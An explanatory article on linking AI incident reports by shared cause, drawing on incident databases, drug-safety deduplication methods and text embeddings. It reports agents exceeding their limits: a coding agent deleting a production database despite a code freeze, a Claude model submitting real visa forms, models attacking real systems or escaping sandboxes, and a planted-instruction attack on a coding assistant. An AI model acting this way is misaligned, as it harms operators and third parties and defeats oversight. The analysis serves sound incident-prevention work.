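# Linking AI incidents by shared cause

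## What it means for two incidents to share a cause

An AI incident is an event, or a continuing episode, in which an AI system had a part in harm or near harm. Volunteers, companies and international bodies collect accounts of incidents, as people in aviation and medicine do, because knowing how a system failed before gives people a better chance of preventing the next failure. To benefit, they have to be able to find the relevant earlier failure. Most collections file incidents by what happened and who was harmed, but one fault can harm different people in different ways. For example, an AI agent (a system that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, rather than only producing text) might wipe a company's database one month and send papers to a government office the next, both times because it carried on when it should have stopped. Filing by harm would not connect these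 two events. Linking incidents by shared cause means trying to find such pairs while excluding pairs that only look alike.

### Reports, incidents and near misses

A report is one account of an event, such as a news story, a user-submitted form or a developer's disclosure. An incident is the event that a report describes, and it may have one report or hundreds. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

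Four public collections matter most here. The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups public reports into incident records. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which clusters news stories about incidents and hazards, meaning potential dangers. AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies") is a repository that its editors compile by hand. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) covers only events involving AI agents and has 487 records. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, explain that they built it because the general collections do not consistently record how an agent failed, including what tools it had, how much freedom it had and what triggered the failure.

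*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how the collections define an incident and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The AIID and AIAAIC include events that nearly or potentially caused harm. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, although AIM also tracks hazards. The "serious incident" that companies must report under the EU AI Act is also defined mostly by actual harm. Leaving out near misses makes it harder to link incidents. A fault probably produces several close calls for each disaster, so a collection of disasters alone lacks much of the evidence that the fault has recurred. Older high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

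There is also no settled rule for whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. AIR gives a whole campaign a single record, however many traces it leaves. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that some AIID entries cover one harm and others hundreds, so the number of entries does not measure the number of failures. When they searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, the twelve matching entries from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

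### Five reports

The rest of the discussion leans on one example, five reports with the letters A to E.

A and B are news stories about the same event. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database, which holds a business's real data. Kumar and colleagues note that it did so during a code freeze, when nobody may change anything, and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. C is about an event in April 2026, when another coding agent deleted a production database and its backups.

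D involved a government form, not a database. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing one of them and had asked it to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic's own disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), lists sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted as one of four categories.

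E goes back to July 2025, when an outsider planted destructive instructions in Q, Amazon's coding assistant.

| Report | On its face | What set it off | Relation to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coding agent deletes a production database | Agent acts during a code freeze | – |
| B | The same | The same | Duplicate |
| C | Coding agent deletes a production database and its backups | Agent's own action | Same kind of event; shared cause plausible |
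| D | Claude model files visa applications | Practice form fails to load | Different kind of event; shared cause possible |
| E | Coding assistant carries destructive instructions | Outsider plants them | Looks similar; different trigger |

A link is a recorded relation between two reports or incidents, and it is not much use without a label for its kind. B is a duplicate of A, a second report of the same incident. Linking them as duplicates keeps one lost database from being counted as two. A and C are separate events of the same kind. Their surface descriptions match, meaning the product, setting, people and harm stated in the reports. (The AIID uses "variant" for a separate incident that resembles a recorded one in its causes, harms and system.) A surface match is a decent reason to look for a shared cause, but it can't establish one, because E matches nearly as well.

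### The fix test

A causal factor is a condition without which an incident would have been less likely or less severe. Every incident has many. Two incidents share a cause when they have a causal factor in common and one fix for it would have made both incidents less likely. To test for this, an analyst names a specific change and asks whether it would have helped in both cases.

The change has to be something that somebody could make, and it has to leave some incidents unprevented. "Never deploy coding agents" would have prevented A, C and E along with many other incidents, so it doesn't help separate incidents by cause. "One fix" is also harder to apply when two companies are involved, because retraining one company's model doesn't change the other's. The same remedy might still work at both, which is useful to know, but that is a weaker link than a faulty component that both companies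 use.

The test separates E from the Replit incident. A stricter check on who may alter the assistant would have kept the planted instructions out of E, but it would not have protected the database on Replit, where nobody had planted anything. Two classification schemes also separate attacks from failures that involve no adversary. AIR keeps its 92 failures with no adversary-supplied trigger apart from attacks. US federal guidance of October 2026 defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer points out that actions directed by an adversary do not count as the primary cause of such an incident.

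E does share a cause with the others if the fix considered is to require a person's approval before any of these tools can delete something important. That fix would have made the Replit deletion and C much less likely, and the instructions in E much less dangerous. E differs from the others in what set it off, but not in what the tool could then do. An engineer who sets permissions therefore has good reason to group all of them together, while a researcher who studies why models misbehave has good reason to leave E out.

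### How far back to look

The same thing happens with incidents that look like obvious repeats. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises that the same outside partner had built. Each time, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. In every case the prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

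The four incidents clearly share a cause at the level of permissions, since Anthropic believes that none of them would have occurred in a properly isolated environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses a fifth case from that summer alongside the first three. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the other incidents, when the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Closing an accidental opening would not have prevented this case, so it does not share that cause with the other four.

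The incident may belong with the others again if its cause is traced one step further back, to the model's disposition. Anthropic sees two failings in the misconfigured exercises: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a readiness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. But the models responded differently when Anthropic edited the evidence and reran them from chosen points in the transcripts. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised its target as a real company, so teaching it to tell real systems from simulated ones would presumably not have helped. It had assumed it was allowed to attack the company because the company shared a name with the fictional target, and it went ahead significantly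 less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

A model's disposition comes from its training. In August Anthropic hypothesised that flawed training environments, meaning tasks that a model can cheat at or cannot solve without cheating, had contributed to the incidents. To test this, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and attacked simulated companies, while the same model before that training, and several public ones, did nothing as bad. This is fairly good evidence that bad environments can produce reckless behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they produced these particular incidents. When Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning, it found no single root cause, and the rate of such reasoning did not rise during training runs.

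The causes go back further still, to the organisation. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Better review might have reduced many kinds of misbehaviour, including kinds that don't resemble a break-in.

Each step back in the causal chain brings more incidents under one cause but makes it harder to show that fixing that cause would have prevented any one of them. A label reading only "shared cause" is therefore incomplete, because readers also need to know how far back the shared cause lies. The label also needs a date, since explanations of causes get revised. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, on the grounds that Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, it said it should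 not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

### Does D belong with the database deletions?

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an incident that looks like D. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July. In both incidents, a Claude model under test sent something untrue to a public authority. But the model in the Philadelphia incident had been told to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. A practice form that loads properly would have removed the trigger in D but would have been irrelevant in Philadelphia.

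The more interesting candidate for a link with D is the deletion on Replit. In both cases, the agent met an obstacle and carried on instead of stopping to ask. Perhaps models learn in training that finishing the task matters most, and so treat both a code freeze and a broken webpage as things to get past. Some evidence supports this hypothesis. In its August advice to outside testers, Anthropic warned that when agents can't complete a task, they will often look for other ways to do it, which makes them more likely to go out of bounds. The company later built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%, so the tendency can be measured and differs between models.

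A reasonable objection is that a code freeze is a prohibition, while a page that won't load is an obstacle. An agent could be scrupulous about prohibitions and careless about obstacles, in which case "carrying on past a block" would be a loose description of two different faults.

Logs would settle part of this by showing what each agent met immediately before it acted and whether it registered the block. Both C and D need this check. If the agent in C met no block before it deleted the database, C doesn't belong in the group, however much it looks like A. Reruns would provide more evidence. One could restart the model in D at the moment the practice form failed, once with a working form and once with an instruction to stop if the form fails, and restart the Replit agent with the freeze worded in different ways. The decisive experiment is the fix test itself, which would involve training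 a model on tasks where the right move is to stop and report, then checking whether both kinds of failure become rarer. If only one does, the hypothesis is wrong, at least for that fix. Even a good result would come from simulations, and Anthropic is cautious about how far results from its own simulations apply to the real world, because its newer models did harm in them only after stating that the environment was simulated.

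### Splitting and lumping

Reports A, B, C and E describe three incidents, since two of the reports cover the same one, and one of the three was an attack. Someone who sorts the five reports by surface features will group these four as stories of coding tools threatening or destroying people's data, and will see a trend. This error, called lumping, treats incidents with different causes as a recurrence, and it can lead people to the wrong remedy. Tighter control over who may alter a coding assistant is a sensible response to E, but it does not make another deletion like the Replit one less likely.

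Splitting, the opposite error, hides a real recurrence. If the hypothesis about D is right, the Replit deletion, C and D belong in one group. Sorting by harm would put the deletions under lost data and D alone under government services, where it would look like a one-off. A collection that requires realised harm might omit D, since the State Department processed none of the applications. The two errors trade off against each other, because a method loose enough to connect a visa form with a deleted database will also propose many false links, which someone has to check.

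## Finding reports of the same event

The simplest link in the five-report example is between A and B, two news stories about the same deletion on Replit. The maintainers of a collection have to find such duplicates before they look for subtler links.

Duplicates have been a problem in drug-safety databases for decades. These databases collect reports of harm that followed a medicine or vaccine, and one patient's case can enter several times. A doctor and a manufacturer may both report it, a follow-up may arrive under a new number, or several companies may read the same published case and all submit it. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) reviews 58 publications on the subject. In VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, about 2.5% of the reports from 2000 to 2010 that had enough detail to check were duplicates.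 The share was 11% for reports drawn from published literature, and by country it ranged from 0.7% in Spain to 15% in the Czech Republic. AI incident collections take most of their material from the press, where outlets often rewrite each other's stories, so their share of duplicates is probably closer to the 11% figure and may well be higher.

The obvious approach is to call two reports duplicates when their fields agree. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, used a slightly looser version on VigiBase and three national databases. They compared drugs, adverse events, age, sex, dates and a few other fields, and allowed one missing entry or one mistyped character. This reduced the main US drug database from 26.3 million reports to 20.3 million. Such rules are easy to explain, but they give every agreement the same weight, so a match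 on paracetamol counts as much as a match on a rarely used drug. Panajotovikj and Mestres also treated a field that was blank in both reports as a match, which makes nearly empty reports more likely to match each other. They acknowledge that their method can miss duplicates and can match reports of different events, but they don't estimate how often it does either.

### Scoring a pair of reports

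Probabilistic record linkage scores each detail that two reports share by how unlikely unrelated reports would be to share it. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the theory in 1969, and most later methods build on it.

The first step is blocking, which reduces the number of comparisons. VigiBase held 44 million reports in January 2026, which makes nearly a quadrillion possible pairs. *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) explains that blocking keeps only the pairs that agree on certain chosen fields. A collection of AI incidents might compare only reports that name the same product. But true duplicates that fail the blocking rule are never compared. For example, a story about "an AI coding tool" would not be compared with a story about the same incident that names Replit.

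Each remaining pair then receives a weight for every field. Let m be the probability that the field agrees when the two reports are duplicates, and u the probability that it agrees when they are unrelated. If the field agrees, it adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score.

People mistype, misremember and round, so m is less than 1, for example 0.9. If a fifth of all reports name a certain product, an unrelated report will name it by chance a fifth of the time, so u is 0.2 and the agreement adds about 2.2. If only one report in a thousand names the product, u is 0.001 and the agreement adds about 9.8. Each point added doubles the odds that the two reports describe the same event, so agreement on the common product multiplies the odds by 4.5 and agreement on the rare one multiplies them by 900. A disagreement adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is about −3 in both cases.

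*Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) estimates m as the share of known duplicate pairs in which the field agrees, and u as the same share among known non-duplicate pairs. If nobody has labelled any pairs, the standard method is to fit m and u to the data with a statistical algorithm.

Fellegi and Sunter added up each pair's weights and compared the total with two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold are linked, pairs below the lower one are not, and people review the pairs in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given error rates, no other rule leaves people fewer pairs to review, as *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) recounts.

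The thresholds have to be high because duplicates are rare among all possible pairs. If 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs in a collection of 1,000 reports are duplicates, the odds that a random pair is a duplicate are about 1 to 1,000. A score of 10 only raises those odds to even.

Adding up the weights also assumes that the fields agree independently, both among duplicates and among unrelated pairs. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) points out that both of Fellegi and Sunter's ways of estimating m and u make this assumption. It often fails in practice. Replit is a coding platform, so two reports that agree on Replit will nearly always agree on "coding agent" too, and adding both weights counts one piece of evidence twice.

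### vigiMatch and its 2026 evaluation

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs VigiBase for the WHO, searches it for duplicates with a program called vigiMatch. The program uses the hit-miss model, which dates from 1990 and treats each recorded value as either a hit, the true value, or a miss, a value drawn at random from all those in the database. Let p be the share of reports with a given value, and c the chance that at least one report of a duplicate pair contains a miss. In the basic form of the model, agreement on that value adds log₂(c + (1−c)/p) to the pair's score, and any disagreement adds log₂(c), which is negative. With c at 0.1, agreement adds 2.2 for a value found in a fifth of reports and 9.8 for a value found in one report in a thousand, while a disagreement subtracts 3.3.

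*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score pairs of reports. Agreement on a rare drug raises the score more than agreement on paracetamol, but a disagreement lowers it by the same amount whichever drugs are involved. Disagreements over adverse events lower it less than disagreements over drugs, because people code adverse events less consistently, even in true duplicates. A blank field adds nothing to the score.

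The older version of vigiMatch has run for more than a decade. In an earlier evaluation it beat rule-based methods and found duplicates that national regulators had missed. The regulators' own rules had flagged some of these pairs, but staff overwhelmed by false alarms had dismissed them. Barrett and colleagues, who all work at the Centre, have now rebuilt the program, and they published an evaluation in October 2026.

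The new version keeps the blocking rule, which requires two reports to share an active ingredient and at least one broad class of adverse event. For each pair that passes, it computes scores for the patient's sex, the patient's age, the date the reaction began, and the drugs and adverse events together, with a correction for drugs and events that often occur together.

One new feature compares all the dates in the two reports, including those in the free text. Each report becomes a row of zeros and ones with a place for every day from 1900 to 2050, smoothed over a week so that dates a few days apart count as a partial match. The other new feature records whether one report cites the other's case number. In a preliminary check, only 76% of such citations pointed to a real duplicate.

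Barrett and colleagues also removed some features, including the reporting country. Two reports from the same country had received a high score for that match if the country had few reports, so they needed less other evidence to be called duplicates.

Fellegi and Sunter's method would add these scores together. The new version learns a weight for each score using a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between labelled duplicates and labelled non-duplicates. It still compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so a reviewer can see which fields most affected the decision. Drugs and vaccines have separate models because vaccination campaigns produce many reports of similar patients with similar complaints. A final rule rejects any pair whose age, sex and dates, taken together, are evidence against a duplicate, however well the drugs match.

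Barrett and colleagues needed known duplicate pairs to measure recall, the share of true duplicates that a method finds. The Centre had 946 such pairs and 871 non-duplicate pairs. It trained the models on 60% of these and kept 10% for the final test. Official drug-safety bodies in the United States, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom provided more than 11,000 further duplicate pairs, which were not used for training. Across the test sets, the new version found 80–85% of the vaccine duplicates and 40–86% of the drug duplicates. The older version, which handles only drugs, found 24–53%.

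Part of the new version's recall comes from how the test pairs were found. Most of the European pairs were found through cited case numbers, which the new version uses as a feature. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the test without that feature, the new version still did better than the old one on every set. No method can find some of the true duplicates, because the anonymised copies in VigiBase lack the details that would identify them.

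Precision, the share of proposed links that are right, needed a different test, since a hand-picked set of duplicates can't show how many false alarms a program raises across billions of pairs. Barrett and colleagues fed random pairs to each model until it had flagged 100, which took 20.5 billion pairs for the new drug model. A doctor then judged each flagged pair. Precision was 54% for drugs and 92% for vaccines, against 41% for the older version. A second author judged the same pairs, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level.)

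With 100 pairs per model, the two drug figures each have a margin of error of about ten points, so the gain from 41% to 54% is likely but not certain. Many of the pairs wrongly flagged as duplicates were related in some other way. Still, nearly half of the drug report pairs that the best available program flags are not duplicates, even though the field has standard forms and coded vocabularies.

### Rare worldwide, common in one country

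The older version did worst in countries whose reports don't resemble the global average. Barrett and colleagues ran both versions on every pair of reports from three countries, and the doctor checked 15 flagged pairs per version for each country.

| Country | Reports | Pairs flagged (old) | Pairs flagged (new) | True duplicates in 15 (old) | True duplicates in 15 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
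| African country A | 19,042 | 42,933 | 409 | 0 | 6 |
| African country B | 4,363 | 1,969 | 137 | 0 | 13 |
| European country | 1,004 | 30 | 21 | 8 | 6 |

The older version took its frequencies from the whole of VigiBase, but a drug that is rare worldwide may be common in a country where a public health programme distributes it. Reports on two unrelated patients in that programme may then match on the drug, the side effect and the approximate date, and the older version would score the match as very unlikely to be chance. In country A it flagged 42,933 pairs, and none of the 15 that the doctor checked was a duplicate. The sample is small, but it makes it unlikely that more than about a fifth of the flagged pairs were duplicates. If the Centre had kept only one report from each flagged group, it would have discarded 5,679 reports, three in ten of those from that country.

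The new version uses frequencies from the country where both reports originate, or global frequencies if the reports come from different countries. It flagged 409 pairs in country A. This is a large improvement, although only 6 of the 15 pairs in its sample were correct.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI incident reports, because a few companies account for so many of them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved, and five companies accounted for 76% of the incidents. The sample leaves out private companies, but incidents are concentrated among those too. OpenAI alone has more incidents in their data than any listed company except Alphabet. When two reports name the same vendor and it has that many incidents, the match is weak evidence that they describe the same event.

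A program that computes u from the whole collection would already allow for big vendors, but it would still give wrong scores to pairs of reports about similar products. Suppose 1% of all AI incidents involve deleted data, so agreement on "deleted data" adds 6.5 points. Among incidents with coding agents, the share might be 30%, and agreement should then add only 1.6 points. Using the general figure would overstate the odds of a duplicate thirtyfold for every pair of coding-agent reports that mention deleted data.

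The remedy is to compute frequencies within the group that both reports belong to, such as one type of product over one period. But small groups contain few known duplicates to learn from. Barrett and colleagues also had this problem, so they had to use the same values in all countries for the parameters that depend on known duplicates.

### How AI incident collections remove duplicates

For the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, and gathered 602 candidates. They looked for pairs with the same identifier, a shared source or quotation, the same vendor and date, or similar titles. A human curator reviewed every proposed link and merged 115 candidates into others, leaving 487 records. The registry lists which candidates went into each record, so outsiders can check the merges.

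A security flaw and a later attack that exploits it stay in one AIR record unless the attack has its own source and raises its own question of real harm. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels, and Kumar and colleagues publish no error rate. The curator's review could catch bad merges, but not duplicates that none of the comparisons had flagged.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) finds reports of the same event automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM represents a summary of each new AI incident or hazard as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It uses the embedding to find the ten existing entries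 with the closest summaries, and a language model judges whether any of them belongs with the new one.

AIM adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues note that coverage often continues for months or years, and conclude that the short window probably splits single incidents across several entries. If B had come out two weeks after A, AIM could easily have recorded the deletion as two events. The OECD gives no error rate.

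Allmendinger and colleagues built the DISC corpus for their study of securities filings by combining AIM with the AIID and AIAAIC. They first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. Next they clustered records dated within 45 days of each other that used similar words, giving more weight to rarer words. A language model then divided each cluster into incidents.

Their published prompt instructs the model to join records if they describe the same occurrence, one continuous episode by the same system and actor, or a response to either. The model must not join separate occurrences of the same kind, trend pieces, or cases of the same harm by different actors. When unsure, it should not merge, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". The older vigiMatch's flags in country A show the harm that ignoring this advice could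 do.

Allmendinger and colleagues took extra care with AIID and AIAAIC records because human editors had already decided to list them separately. The model could not merge two of these records while dividing a cluster. Instead, it judged such pairs one by one. When it judged that a pair described the same event, two more runs checked the pair without seeing the first verdict, and the majority verdict was final. The process produced 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from AIM.

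The 45-day limit may be a weak point. In records that give both dates, the median gap between the start of the harm and the date a database listed it under was 117 days, so two databases could well list the same event under dates more than 45 days apart. Shared article links and a later check across clusters would match some of these pairs, but nobody knows how many. Allmendinger and colleagues report high agreement between the model and a human coder on incident labels, but they give no figure for the grouping.

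On social media, many users have similar bad experiences with the same few products, so posts about different events can look alike. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on X in which people showed AI systems apparently deceiving them or acting against their wishes, and reduced 895 reports to 698 incidents. The researchers grouped posts with similar text, then merged groups that named the same product and action (such as Claude deleting data) within 60 days, if their texts were also similar enough. They reviewed 14 viral incidents by hand. Two strangers could easily lose data to the same popular product within two months, so a match on product and action is weak evidence that two posts describe the same event, and the method relies mostly on comparing the text. The researchers accept that their count could be too high or too low, but did not measure by how much.

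One project, *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), does publish error rates. It sorted 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. For each report, the system retrieves the 150 closest by full text and the 150 closest by extracted facts, such as the people involved, the cause and the result. A trained classifier then judges whether each pair describes the same event. The test treated the groupings in the AIID and AIAAIC as correct. Precision was 0.506 and recall 0.822, so about half of the pairs that the system linked were wrong. It produced 476 clusters for 351 true incidents, which overstates the count by more than a third. These figures may not hold for the whole collection, because about two-thirds of it comes from a Chinese news archive that the test did not cover.

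To turn linked pairs of reports into groups, Zhang and colleagues add a report to a cluster only if it links to every report already there. They had earlier tried grouping all reports that were connected, even if only through other reports, but a single cluster took in more than 260,000 reports, nearly the entire collection. Without a rule like the current one, one article that recounts both the Replit deletion and the April 2026 deletion in report C could merge the two incidents.

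AIR, AIM and DISC could measure the precision of their merges with fairly little work by doing as Barrett and colleagues did, drawing 100 merged pairs at random and having someone who hasn't seen the original decision judge each one. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a set of independently confirmed duplicates.

### Scoring A, B and C

The table applies the method to the reports from the example, comparing report A with three others, including D, the one about the visa applications. The inputs are invented but plausible: m is 0.9 for every field, and 20% of the reports in the collection concern deleted data, 1% name Replit and 2% date the event to July 2025.

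| Field | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | +2.2 | +2.2 | −3.0 |
| Product | +6.5 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Month | +5.5 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Total | 14.2 | −4.4 | −9.6 |

In the collection of 1,000 reports described earlier, where a score of 10 means even odds, the odds that A and B are duplicates are about 18 to 1. C scores far below any sensible threshold for a duplicate. Both results are correct, since C describes a different deletion by a different agent nine months later. The DISC prompt would also treat A and C as separate occurrences of the same kind.

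For the same reason, the method cannot find a shared cause. It compares the details that identify a single event, and two incidents with the same cause can differ on all of them. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to admit C would also admit any two reports that share only the month, and it would still exclude D.

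## Matching reports by the similarity of their text

The agents in D and the Replit deletion may have responded to an obstacle in a similar way. Most collections have no field for this, but the text of a report may mention it, so comparing whole texts might find links that comparing fields misses.

### From text to numbers

To compare texts, software first turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network gives each token its own list of numbers. These numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers in a story about loans than in one about rivers. The software then combines the tokens' lists into one for the whole text, for example by averaging them. Developers train the network on examples, often pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer,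 adjusting it until paired texts get more similar lists than unrelated texts do.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a single number seldom has a meaning a person could name. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, measuring how much a text is about coding tools, lost data and public authorities. Report A's embedding might be (4, 3, 0) and report C's (3, 4, 0).

Cosine similarity treats the two lists as arrows from the same starting point and measures how closely their directions agree:

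cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, which for A and C gives 4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0 = 24. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. Each length is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is √(16 + 9 + 0) = 5 for both arrows. The similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

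| Report | Invented embedding | Similarity to A | Similarity to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deletion on Replit | (4, 3, 0) | – | 0.19 |
| C: deletion of a database and its backups | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| E: destructive instructions in a coding assistant | (4, 1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| D: visa applications | (1, 0, 4) | 0.19 | – |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | (0, 0, 4) | 0.00 | 0.97 |

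A search for texts like A would return C first and then E, the attack, while D would rank much lower. A search for texts like D would return the false tip, which a working practice form would not have prevented. These numbers are made up to show how the ranking can go wrong, and it would take experiments to find out whether real embeddings behave this way.

### The AIID's similarity tool

The AIID has had a tool of this kind since 2022. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) describes the tool, which the three built as students at Oregon State University. It uses Longformer, a neural network designed for long documents, to process the first 2,000 tokens of a text. Longformer places a special marker at the start, and the tool uses the numbers computed for that marker as the embedding of the whole text. Each incident's embedding is a weighted average of the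 embeddings of its reports. When someone pastes a new report into the submission form, the tool computes the cosine similarity between the report's embedding and that of every stored incident, then lists the closest incidents. Editors use the list to check whether the database already has the incident.

Broce and colleagues tested the tool by holding out reports already in the database and checking whether it matched each one to its own incident. It did so about 94% of the time. It gave odd results for texts of only a few sentences, because Longformer represents short and long texts differently. Incidents with few reports also seemed less likely to get high scores. Averaging may explain this, since an average over ten news stories keeps what the stories have in common, while the embedding of a single story also reflects how one journalist wrote it. Such a bias would make it harder to spot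 a recurrence early, when the earlier incident may have only one report.

### How often the right incident comes up

In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods that rank incidents by how well they match a report's title and text. They used an October 2024 copy of the AIID, which held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports after they removed entries about harms that had not yet happened. They used 75% of the reports for training, 12.5% for validation and the last 12.5%, or 475 reports, for testing.

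| Method | Right incident in top 3 | Right incident in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 58% | 67% |
| Keyword search with added text from a language model | 70% | 79% |
| Cross-encoder, RoBERTa | 51% | 74% |
| Cross-encoder, MiniLM | 67% | 84% |
| Sentence model, DistilBERT | 97% | 99% |
| Sentence model, MPNet | 98% | 99% |
| Sentence model, MiniLM | 98% | 99% |

BM25, a keyword search method, scores an incident by the words it shares with the report and gives rarer words more weight. A cross-encoder processes the report and the incident together and outputs one score for the pair. The sentence models embed each text separately and compare the embeddings by cosine similarity. Russo and colleagues fine-tuned the cross-encoders and sentence models on AIID data. The lack of fine-tuning can't fully explain BM25's low score, because the fine-tuned cross-encoders also did badly.

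The best sentence model, MiniLM, ranked the right incident first for about 95% of the reports. Given only titles, it ranked the right incident in the top three 77% of the time. Text length made little difference. Reports shorter than the median scored 99%, and longer ones scored 97%.

The test was probably easier than an editor's job, because many of the reports an editor receives are about new incidents. The 475 test reports are an eighth of all the reports, so Russo and colleagues seem to have split the collection by report rather than by incident. Incidents have nearly five reports on average, so the model had probably trained on other reports of most of the incidents in the test.

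Russo and colleagues also tested how the model would perform as the database grew. They sorted the training reports by date and trained five versions of the model, the first on the oldest 571 reports, the second on the oldest 1,142, and so on up to 2,855. The right incident was in the top three for 92%, 94%, 88%, 95% and 95% of the test reports. They describe this as a consistent improvement, although the third version did worse than the first two. The fifth version had as much training data as the model in the main experiment but scored three points lower, and they don't explain why.

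Neither experiment tested reports of new incidents, since every test report belonged to one of the 815 incidents on the list. A ranking always has a top three, even when no incident on the list is right, so an editor would also need a similarity cutoff below which to ignore all the suggestions. A more realistic test would search only the records that existed when each report arrived. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a tool that looks for the causes of faults in large computer systems, tests the tool this way.

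### What counts as a right answer

In their tests, Broce and colleagues and Russo and colleagues treated the incident to which an AIID editor had assigned the report as the right answer. Editors assign reports by event. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to search the database for the people and organisations involved, system names, locations, case names and distinctive phrases. A new source about the same underlying event as an existing incident goes under that incident, even if the source is a lawsuit or a regulator's finding from long afterwards.

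A model can therefore score well by matching names, places and dates. Russo and colleagues give the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey and sent 24 workers to hospital. One report's headline gives the number of workers treated and the other's gives the number hospitalised, but both reports mention Amazon, New Jersey and bear repellent. Hardly any other incident in the database can involve all three, so a model can match the reports without any information on why the robot hit the can. If the same fault later made a robot crush a box of batteries in Ohio, the two incidents would share a cause, but their reports would share few distinctive words.

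The 98% figure is good evidence that embeddings can find reports of the same event, but it doesn't show whether they can find incidents with the same cause. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may overlook causal mechanisms that the reports don't describe. The editors' guide describes similarity between two incidents as an informal observation, and says that even the AIID's formal "related incident" link doesn't prove that they have the same cause.

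When people have grouped AIID reports using embeddings, the groups have followed subject matter. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, embedded the reports with BERT, an older network, and clustered them. Self-driving cars formed the most prominent cluster, and robots, deepfakes and social media moderation also separated from the rest. Two self-driving cars can crash for different reasons, so a cluster like this is at best a list of incidents that might share a cause. Du (2026) notes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that a store of embeddings can be used to find what is most similar, but not what caused what.

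### Similar symptoms, different causes

Computer operations provides more direct evidence. Engineers who keep large online services running write up each failure and look for earlier ones like it. Researchers can also break a test system on purpose, so they know the true cause of each failure, which is rarely possible with AI incidents.

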